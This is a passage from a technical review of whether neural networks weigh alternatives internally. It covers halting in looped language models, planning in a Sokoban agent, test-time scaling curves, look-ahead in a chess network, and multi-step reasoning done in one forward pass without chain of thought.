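In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, four form the loop and two produce the output, so 32 iterations give a depth of 132 layers. The loop starts from a random state and receives the input again at every iteration. Training used a random number of iterations, 32 on average, and included no halting unit. To decide when to stop early, Geiping and colleagues compared the model's predictions at successive iterations using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.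 When the divergence fell below 0.0005, the model stopped iterating and wrote the token.

They applied this rule to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, which the model answered in free text. It stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took 3.5 more iterations per token on moral scenarios. That ordering is hard to explain by difficulty alone. These figures average over every token the model wrote, so they mostly reflect how quickly its choice of next word settled.

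Accuracy rises with the number of iterations, but at very different rates on different tests.

| Iterations | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (recall of science facts) | MMLU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On ARC-Easy, each iteration between the first and the fourth adds more than seven percentage points of accuracy, while each one between the sixteenth and the thirty-second adds less than 0.1. On MMLU, the model needs more than eight iterations to gain much over the 25% expected from guessing. Longer inputs also need more iterations. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contains no worked examples, and after 32 when it contains 25 to 50. The questions are the same, so the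 model uses the extra iterations to make use of the examples.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have at most four loops and a trained exit gate in the style of PonderNet. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes two stages of training for the gate. The developers first train it together with the rest of the model, under a prior that favours no particular depth. They then freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate, based on how much one more loop would reduce the prediction error. This second stage is close to Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop thinking.

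However, Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, found that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token, then applies the gate and reads out the prediction from the loop the gate selects. Timing the model would therefore not reveal any variation in the gate's choices.

Training can also produce a gap between the number of iterations the gate predicts and the number the model runs. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a limit of eight iterations. When they trained the gate on a weighted mixture of all iterations, as Graves did, it predicted an average of fewer than four iterations per token, but tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. The usual rule stops a token when its accumulated chance of stopping reaches 90%, so a token with an 18% chance of stopping at the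 last iteration runs all eight, even if its predicted average is 3.7.

Wu and colleagues fixed this by scoring the prediction at each iteration separately and adding a strong prior in favour of early stops. Tokens then stopped after about three iterations. With a weak prior they ran for more than six, even when the stopping rule required an accumulated chance of only 5%. The designer chooses the strength of the prior, as with Graves's τ. When 32 sequences ran together, each position took 4.4 to 4.7 iterations because the whole batch had to wait for its slowest token. Running time would then largely reflect text unrelated to the decision in question.

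### Which inputs get more steps?

The clearest link between difficulty and steps comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested networks with up to six loops on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some of the networks had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight on each loop's error, with early loops weighted more heavily. When an expression contained more operations, these networks' predictions stayed uncertain for more loops and their internal states settled more slowly. Stopping them as soon as the prediction was confident enough gave 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops. Networks trained with a gate also stopped later on longer expressions, but none of those in the main comparison reached 99% accuracy. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*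 (2026) found that cutting the number of loops hurt accuracy most on harder puzzles, and that extra loops helped up to about 64.

The pattern is much less regular for language. Popescu and colleagues ran Ouro's gate on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The smaller Ouro model got 83% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones, but averaged slightly more loops on the easy ones, 2.72 against 2.65. In a separate timing test with different thresholds, it averaged more loops on the hard questions, 2.65 against 2.53. They had tuned the threshold separately for each set, so the averages reflect the tuning as much as the questions.

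Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, avoided this problem by running every loop and recording what the model would have predicted after each one. They compared eight looped models on mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. In every model, the number of times the top prediction changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest problems. Most tokens in the solution to a hard problem are easy to predict, so an average over tokens could hide a few difficult ones, but predictions clearly don't change much more often throughout a hard problem. The one exception in the study was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the number of changes rose from 1.3 per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

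Wu and colleagues tested whether the stopping rule gives extra steps to the tokens that need them. They kept the step counts the rule had chosen but assigned them to tokens at random, which should make predictions worse if the rule had been sending steps where they were useful. Error rose only slightly, from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte of text. This increase was about two-fifths of the model's advantage over one that ran every token for the same number of iterations. Most of the rest of that advantage came from the model's ability to work well at any depth.

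### More steps than the answer needs

Looped models often run for longer than they need to. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ouro performs well with an average of about 2.5 loops and Huginn with about eight. Extra loops can also reduce accuracy. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops instead of four, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. In the version trained for reasoning, the loops replaced 9.1% of first guesses that had been right with wrong ones and corrected 7.0% that had been wrong.

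*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for puzzles. Its network, also called BDH-CQ, has 150 million parameters and updates an internal state repeatedly before it answers, without writing out any reasoning. The user, not the network, sets the effort. In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the network sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that links the grids in each pair, then apply it to a new grid. It solved 118 of 400 tasks at the standard setting and 111 at the minimum setting, which used a third as much compute. It solved 105 tasks at both settings, so most of the tasks it solved didn't need the extra compute. It solved 13 tasks only at the standard setting and 6 only at the minimum. If the settings were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so the minimum setting may be no worse.

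In another test, Engdahl and colleagues trained the network at several levels of effort, and accuracy fell more steeply. The network solved 29.5% of tasks at high effort, 27% at medium and 21% at low, although low effort cut the cost by only 22%. The two tests probably reduced different parts of the work. The complete system also constructs and ranks candidate answers, and its implementation is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much of either saving came from running fewer latent steps.

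### What a late stop can mean

A network that stops late may have been comparing alternatives, converging slowly on one answer, or assigning low confidence to the answer it reached. The likely explanation depends partly on the stopping rule.

When a network has to predict a fair coin flip, the right prediction is 50% heads, and more computation can't improve it. A rule that stops the network only when its confidence is high would run it to its limit, while a rule that stops it when the prediction no longer changes would stop it almost at once. Low confidence therefore explains late stops under the confidence rules that Popescu and colleagues used, because those rules measure it directly. It doesn't explain the pauses in Graves's networks, which took no extra steps on ID numbers even though their predictions there were very uncertain.

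Geiping and colleagues' rule measures how much the prediction changes, not whether the most likely token changes. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the probability of the first goes from 60% to 62% in one iteration. The KL divergence is about 0.0008, which is above the threshold, so the model continues even though the most likely token is the same. If the probability instead goes from 49% to 50.5%, the divergence is about 0.00045, which is below the threshold, so the model stops even though the most likely token has changed.

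Slow convergence accounts for most of the late stops that researchers have examined closely. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the top choice was already final for 76% to 89% of generated tokens after the first iteration, although 73% to 88% of the total change in the probabilities was still to come. Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the choice was final, and the gate of another model, LoopUS, signalled one 16.6 iterations after. In these models, the later iterations mostly increase the lead of a token that is already the final choice.

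Work on the models' internals fits this account. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that looped models often settle into a fixed cycle, in which the layers repeat the same computation on every loop. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, examined why scores keep changing after the answer has stopped changing. Part of the change is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A stopping rule based only on the size of the changes will therefore keep the model running while scores shift in ways that can't affect the answer. Pagadala's results also suggest that a good stopping rule mostly detects convergence. On multiple-choice questions, a classifier trained to predict whether Ouro's answer would change again showed no clear advantage over measuring the KL divergence between successive loops.

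Huginn is the best candidate for weighing alternatives. Only 33% of its tokens reached their final choice in the first iteration, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 iterations for 90% to do so. On average, the leading token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times. But Huginn starts from random noise and makes its first prediction after only eight layers, compared with at least 24 for Ouro, so some of the early leading tokens may mostly reflect that noise.

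An ordinary calculation can also change a model's leading prediction. Someone adding 47 and 38 might write 7 in the tens column, then correct it to 8 after carrying the 1 from the units, without ever weighing 7 against 8. Longer numbers produce more carries, which could explain why Huginn's predictions changed more often when the numbers had more digits.

An early, stable leader does not rule out deliberation either. Engdahl and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that a single internal state can carry several search paths at once, so a network could compare candidates while the same one remained the leader. Ouro could also finish comparing them within its first loop, in which case counting loops would not reveal the comparison.

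To settle the question, researchers would have to decode what the loops compute. In the main attempt to do this for Huginn, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*) tracked how highly the model ranked a problem's intermediate and final results across iterations. They found limited evidence of a readable chain of reasoning, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Huginn may still carry out computation in a form their methods couldn't decode. Even a clear series of intermediate results, though, would show only that Huginn works in steps, not that it compares answers.

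## If a network does better with more time, is it weighing alternatives?

A network that does better with more time isn't necessarily weighing alternatives, because it may be using the time to finish a calculation that involves none. The program that halves its error at every step is 32 times closer to the answer after ten steps than after five, although it only ever holds one candidate. To find out what the extra time is for, researchers have to examine what the network computes during it. They have done this most thoroughly for a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, which does use some of its extra time to weigh alternatives.

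A Sokoban player moves around a small walled grid and tries to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan in this game without being given a simulator of the game or a search procedure. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Their network, called a DRC, keeps its memory in a grid that matches the board. In the main version, three layers update this memory three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

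Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. One of their criteria was that a planner should make good use of extra thinking time. To test this, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about five percentage points. A simpler network with memory, a fully connected LSTM, did not improve.

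They took this as a sign of planning but deliberately left the mechanism out of their definition. They argued that a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly might also deserve to count as planning. Under the definitions of deliberation and reaction, such a network would be reacting if it could only ever produce one candidate.

### Which levels benefit?

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC with 1.29 million parameters. To add a thinking step, they showed the network the same picture of the board again and ignored the move it chose. Six thinking steps before the first move raised success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. Success fell slightly with more than 16 steps.

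*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports success rates of 76.6% without thinking steps and 81.3% with six. It also shows how the results changed across 50,000 levels.

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| No longer solved | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with a better score | 19.0% |
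| Solved both times, with the same score | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with a worse score | 5.3% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.5% |

The more thinking steps the agent needed to solve a level, the harder the level tended to be, as measured by the length of its shortest solution. But the number of thinking steps was only weakly related to how much work the level took for A*, a standard search algorithm. This suggests that the network doesn't search the way A* does, although it could still be searching with different heuristics.

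The extra time helped mostly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. On one such level, it started by pushing a box one square to the right, which later made it impossible to get another box to its target. After six thinking steps, it started with a different box and solved the level.

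Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network for two billion game steps, but most of the benefit from extra time had appeared by 70 million. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Meanwhile, the agent's success rate on medium levels without extra time rose from 48% after 100 million steps to 77% at the end of training, so there were fewer failures left for extra time to fix.

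This decline could mean that the network had learned heuristics that made deliberation unnecessary on medium levels. But Taufeeque and colleagues suspect it had also become better at taking extra time when needed. If so, forced thinking steps would help less even though the network was deliberating as much as before.

### Walking in circles

The agent can take extra time by walking in a loop without touching a box. Every step carries a small penalty, so these loops look like wasted moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

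Several experiments suggest that the loops serve as thinking time. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps on at least 60% of levels. Thirty steps is about the length of a typical solution on the ordinary training levels.

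The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict where the agent would later push each box. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 51% at the start of loops and 68% at comparable moments outside them. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. The agent therefore tended to loop when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster than usual during loops.

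In another experiment, they retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did it, but the total number of steps it spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. Training seems to favour the delay itself, regardless of how the agent spends it.

Whether the agent loops in order to think is less clear. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop did little better than always predicting a loop. An agent with an unfinished plan might just wander until some push becomes attractive, which would also explain why thinking steps remove the loops. Either way, the agent takes longer when its plan is less complete, even though the network has no halting unit.

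### What changes during the extra steps?

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a DRC plans internally. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so the network itself was representing its future moves and pushes.

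They then gave the agent five thinking steps in each of 1,000 games. The network updates its memory three times per step, so this added 15 updates. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these updates, which means the plan in the network's memory moved closer to what the agent would eventually do.

The network changed some plans completely. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box and its target. A few ticks later, it had switched to a longer route that kept the corridor open. In another level, it planned to push two boxes onto the same target, then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed by hand, so the examples don't show how often such revisions happen.

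To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's memory so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time when they changed the plan for its own path, and 56% to 81% of the time when they changed the plan for a box's path, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

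Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking time. The benefit became reliable only once the network had learned to represent its plans well.

### Does the network compare plans?

These results are better evidence of planning than the performance gain alone, which shows only that the network does something useful with the extra time. The probes show that its plan improves, the altered memories show that it acts on the plan, and the saved copies link the plan to the gain.

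However, a reaction could in principle produce most of these results. A network that refined a single plan step by step, much as the program halves its error, would also do better with more time, and its moves would also change if someone altered its plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search, because they had found no sign that it held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them.

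*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found such a mechanism by tracing the connections in the same network. Parts of the network's memory store planned moves directly. One part, for example, is active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Connections in the network extend the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, which allows another path to form.

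When two paths compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between them, both routes stayed active.

This is deliberation, because the network holds competing proposals, strengthens or weakens them, and acts on the winner. In 2022, Sourbut thought it was unclear whether any artificial system had learned to do this. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail, but they found the same main mechanisms in four others trained from different random starting points.

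The network evaluates plans crudely. Paths grow by a few squares per tick, so the shorter of two paths usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer path. The network doesn't seem to score paths by length. The process resembles a race between two accumulators of evidence more than a chess program's comparison of calculated scores.

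### More time for a language model

Developers can give a language model more test-time compute in several ways. They can make it write a longer chain of thought. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, which is to block the marker that would end the model's reasoning and add the word "Wait" so that it continues. Developers can also sample many answers to the same question and choose among them, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls the most common form of test-time scaling. Or they can have an outside search program decide which partial solutions the model should continue.

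In all three cases, accuracy may rise with the number of tokens, but the part that evaluates the answers may lie outside the model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one is right. How often the whole system succeeds depends on how it picks one of the ten.

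| How the system picks from ten attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| First answer accepted by a checker that passes every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones | 50% |
| Most common answer, if no two wrong answers are the same | 65% |
| A checker that never makes mistakes | 89% |

The model is the same in every row. Even if it only reacted to its input, with some randomness in its output, an outside checker would still raise the system's success rate from 20% to 89%. Choosing the most common answer more than triples the success rate without checking whether any answer is right. We therefore can't infer from the gain whether the model itself evaluates answers.

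With the unreliable checker, the system's accuracy curve would level off at 50%, however many attempts it made. Out of every 100 answers, the checker accepts all 20 right ones and 20 of the 80 wrong ones, so only half the accepted answers are right. The model would keep producing right answers, but the checker couldn't tell them from the wrong ones it accepts.

Real questions also differ in difficulty. If a model always answered the same fifth of the questions correctly and always failed on the rest, its average success rate would also be 20%, but ten attempts would be no better than one. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how the model's chance of success varies between questions, which has nothing to do with whether it deliberates.

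### A scaling curve for programming

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains from several of these methods on 456 hard programming problems. In the full system, a language model writes a program and then checks it eight times without running it. If any check rejects the program, the model revises it using one of the criticisms. The system can repeat this for up to 16 rounds and run up to 16 such threads in parallel. At the end, it chooses the program that passed the most checks.

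| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Independent attempts, ranked by checks | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread of checks and revisions | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread of checks and revisions | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads of checks and revisions | 7.6 million | 61% |

Returns diminished quickly. Going from 60,000 to 160,000 tokens, with checks and revisions, added 15 percentage points, while the last six points took about 15 times as many tokens. Revising worked better than starting over at every budget tested, because each revision could respond to a specific criticism.

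The full system clearly deliberates, since it proposes programs, evaluates them and submits the best. But its designers built that loop, and anyone could see it in the code without measuring compute. The curve doesn't show whether the model also compares alternatives while writing a single program.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the checks limited the system. When an early version of the model made eight independent attempts at each problem, ranking them by the model's own checks solved about 48% of problems, while a perfect checker would have solved 54%. Even a perfect checker can't help if every attempt is wrong, and their strongest version found a correct program for only about 73% of problems in 256 attempts. With even a 2% chance of success per attempt on every problem, that figure would have been above 99%.

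A different result is more informative about what happens within one attempt. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only to judge whether existing programs were correct. Its success rate at writing programs in one attempt then rose from about 20% to 26%, but with 256 attempts it solved about as many problems as before. The model may have become better at catching its own mistakes as it wrote, without gaining any new ideas. The result would also fit if training had taught it to avoid common mistakes in the first place, which would be amortised computation.

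The researchers also found that, over the course of training, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens the model wrote. Each point on that curve comes from a different version of the model, and later versions wrote more and had more training. The curve therefore can't show how much any one version gained from writing more.

A gain from a longer chain of thought is harder to explain without internal evaluation, because no outside checker chooses the answer. If a model makes ten attempts within one chain of thought and ends with the right answer far more often than it would with a single attempt, something in the model must be selecting that answer. But the model might only be repeating its most frequent answer. Or it might be using the extra tokens for one long calculation rather than separate attempts.

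### When extra time doesn't help

If a network doesn't improve with more time, it may not deliberate at all. This could be true of the LSTM that Guez and colleagues tested. It probably also played much worse than the DRC, since even a larger LSTM solved only 74% of ordinary levels, compared with the DRC's 99%. But Guez and colleagues didn't examine the tested LSTM's internals, so it may have compared moves in a way that extra steps didn't improve.

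Another possibility is that the network has already finished deliberating, so more time doesn't help. The DRC's success rate stops rising after six thinking steps, although the mechanism that compares paths is still there. On half of the medium levels, even the first six steps made no difference to the score.

The network may also be unable to use the time, or may never have learned to. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory, so showing it the same board again only makes it repeat the same calculation. Yet a probe could predict its box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, and the plan improved from its first layers to its middle ones. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead in a chess network that chooses moves without an outside search.

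Even a network with memory may gain very little from extra time. Bush and colleagues tested a DRC with a single layer that updates its memory nine times per move. With five thinking steps, it solved only 0.8% more of the medium levels, but its plan still improved over those steps, and altering the plan changed its behaviour. A language model whose training did not encourage long chains of thought might likewise produce extra tokens without improving its answer, and some models become less accurate when they reason for longer.

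The average success rate can also stay flat while the results on many individual problems change. Six thinking steps took the main DRC from failure to success on 6.9% of all levels, and from success to failure on 2.2%. If both figures had been 6.9%, the success rate would have stayed the same, even though the extra time would have changed the outcome on about one level in seven.

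## How much evaluation fits into one fixed forward pass?

A single forward pass can include several moves of look-ahead in chess, or two or three steps of factual reasoning. In some networks, it also represents more than one candidate at a time. Measuring compute doesn't reveal any of this, because a standard transformer does almost the same amount of work in every pass.

Each layer carries out the same multiplications whatever numbers it receives. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, since each layer compares the current token with all the earlier ones. Some models send different tokens through different groups of weights, called experts, but they normally use the same number of experts for each token. If two questions are equally long, the model therefore does practically the same amount of computation for the first token of its answer, even if one question is much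 harder.

*Searching for Search* points out that a transformer can't reuse its layers within a pass, so it has to learn the same scoring machinery twice to score candidates twice in succession. The fixed number of layers therefore rules out long searches that examine one candidate after another, but a network could still run a short search or evaluate many candidates in parallel.

### Strong chess without search

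Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish, which chooses its moves by searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicted these estimates well enough to reach a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people and to solve 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the puzzle result.

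To choose a move, however, the program runs this network once for every legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest estimate. The designers thus built a simple form of deliberation around the network. The number of passes depends on the number of legal moves, so a position with forty legal moves takes forty passes even if the best move is obvious.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that picks a move in a single pass. Among small networks with 9 million parameters, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the version that rates every move solved 83.3%. The extra passes probably explain little of the difference, because the version that rates every move had nearly thirty times as many training examples. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the additional examples were the main reason for its lead.

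A single pass can still produce strong chess. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, normally combines a tree search with a policy network. The policy network gives every legal move a probability in one pass. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 without any search, almost the same as their own largest network. With a search of 400 simulated continuations, Leela was rated 2858. By the standard rating formula, that 566-point gap means Leela with search would take about 96% of the points against Leela without it.

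### Looking ahead inside Leela

Playing strength alone doesn't show whether Leela's policy network looks ahead or relies on amortised heuristics. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network's internals. The network has 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares affect its choice of move.

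"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela Chess Zero on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the right first move was no longer as good. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the original run. In layer 10, copying the square where the player's second move would land cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13% on average. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, copying the most influential other square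 would have cut it only to about 37%.

They also traced how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads are components that move information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. The strength of this connection is a single number, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18% or lower.

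Other heads match how particular pieces move. Some connect squares a knight's move apart, and others connect squares along a rook's path. In the example, the rook heads may detect that a rook on h4 would attack the king. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from the landing square of the player's second move, the network assigned the right first move a much lower probability in 60% of puzzles. The network therefore seems to take the consequences of a later move into account when choosing the current one. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random.

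Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were hard to judge by heuristics, and the effects were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, so we don't know how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. A network that could work out the consequences of only one move in each position might have produced the same results.

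### Two lines of play in one pass

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for alternative lines of play in the same network. He selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves roughly equal probability and their follow-ups landed on different squares. Disrupting the activations for one follow-up often made the other first move more likely. The network therefore represents the continuations of both moves, and those representations affect which move it picks.

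This is probably deliberation, since the network represents two candidate moves and adjusts the strength of each according to where it leads. But the two lines may not interact until the end, when the probabilities have to add up to one and weakening one move therefore strengthens the others. The main attention head seemed to handle each line separately.

Cruz also found that the network looks further ahead than Jenner and colleagues had tested. A probe detected some information about the player's fourth move, though with low accuracy. How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in checkmate.

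That dependence could reflect pattern recognition, since a network might store future squares as part of a familiar mating attack. Cruz concedes that his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. However, the main head responded to similar patterns whether they came up immediately or several moves later, which suggests a reusable mechanism more than a collection of memorised attacks.

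The network may work out the right line and still play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. About 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the late layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

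In a sense, the late layers are evaluating here, because they lower the standing of a candidate move that looks dangerous. They do it poorly, although the network can do better. It can also estimate who is winning in a given position, and for 97% of these puzzles, it gave the player a better chance after the right move than after the move it had chosen. Two more passes, one for each resulting position, would therefore have corrected almost all of these mistakes. A single pass doesn't use all of the network's ability to evaluate when choosing a move.

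### Combining facts without writing anything

Researchers test what a language model can do without a chain of thought by asking it multi-step questions and requiring an immediate answer. For example, they might ask, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to retrieve the age, 86, and then the element, radon.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name often appears near that country's in its training data, or because the United States is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared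 together in training.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, so they could not have memorised the combinations. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Models can therefore combine facts without writing anything, though not reliably. One possible reason for the failures is that the second fact has to be available in layers above those that retrieve the first, and a newly taught fact may not be.

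In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the most detailed figures by model in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. He built questions by chaining facts that the models could already state but that were unlikely to have appeared together in their training data. He also made sure that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time. In some tests, he inserted a count from 1 to 300 as filler between the question and the answer.

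| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results at a little under 10%. Newer models seem to handle longer chains of questions. In informal trials later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered many of these with no reported reasoning, although it sometimes failed the hardest ones.

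When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Four simple lookups can therefore fit into one forward pass, so the number of steps isn't the only obstacle. Recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding it in the text, or it may fail more often.

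Greenblatt found a similar improvement in mathematics. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), he estimated that Opus 4.5 could immediately solve half of the problems that take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, about 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

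Memorised answers probably don't explain this result. Greenblatt rejected better-known sets of problems because Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them however hard the problems were, which suggested that it had seen the answers. Its success rate fell as difficulty rose on the more obscure problems he used instead. Amortised computation is harder to rule out. Most of the problems needed little more than arithmetic and basic algebra, so a model could solve many of them by applying a well-practised method without considering another. The chains of facts show that a pass can hold several dependent steps, like those in long division, but they don't require weighing alternatives either.

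### Why meaningless text helps

The gains from filler in the table are surprising because counting to 300 adds no information about Tesla or radon. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that models could learn to use meaningless tokens on narrow tasks with special training. More recent models use them without it. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Greenblatt found that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots gave 50%, while placeholder Latin and repeating the problem five times each gave 51%.

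The gain came from the filler tokens themselves, rather than from the prompt encouraging more effort by mentioning extra space to process the problem. When Greenblatt promised filler in the prompt but left it out, accuracy stayed at about 46%.

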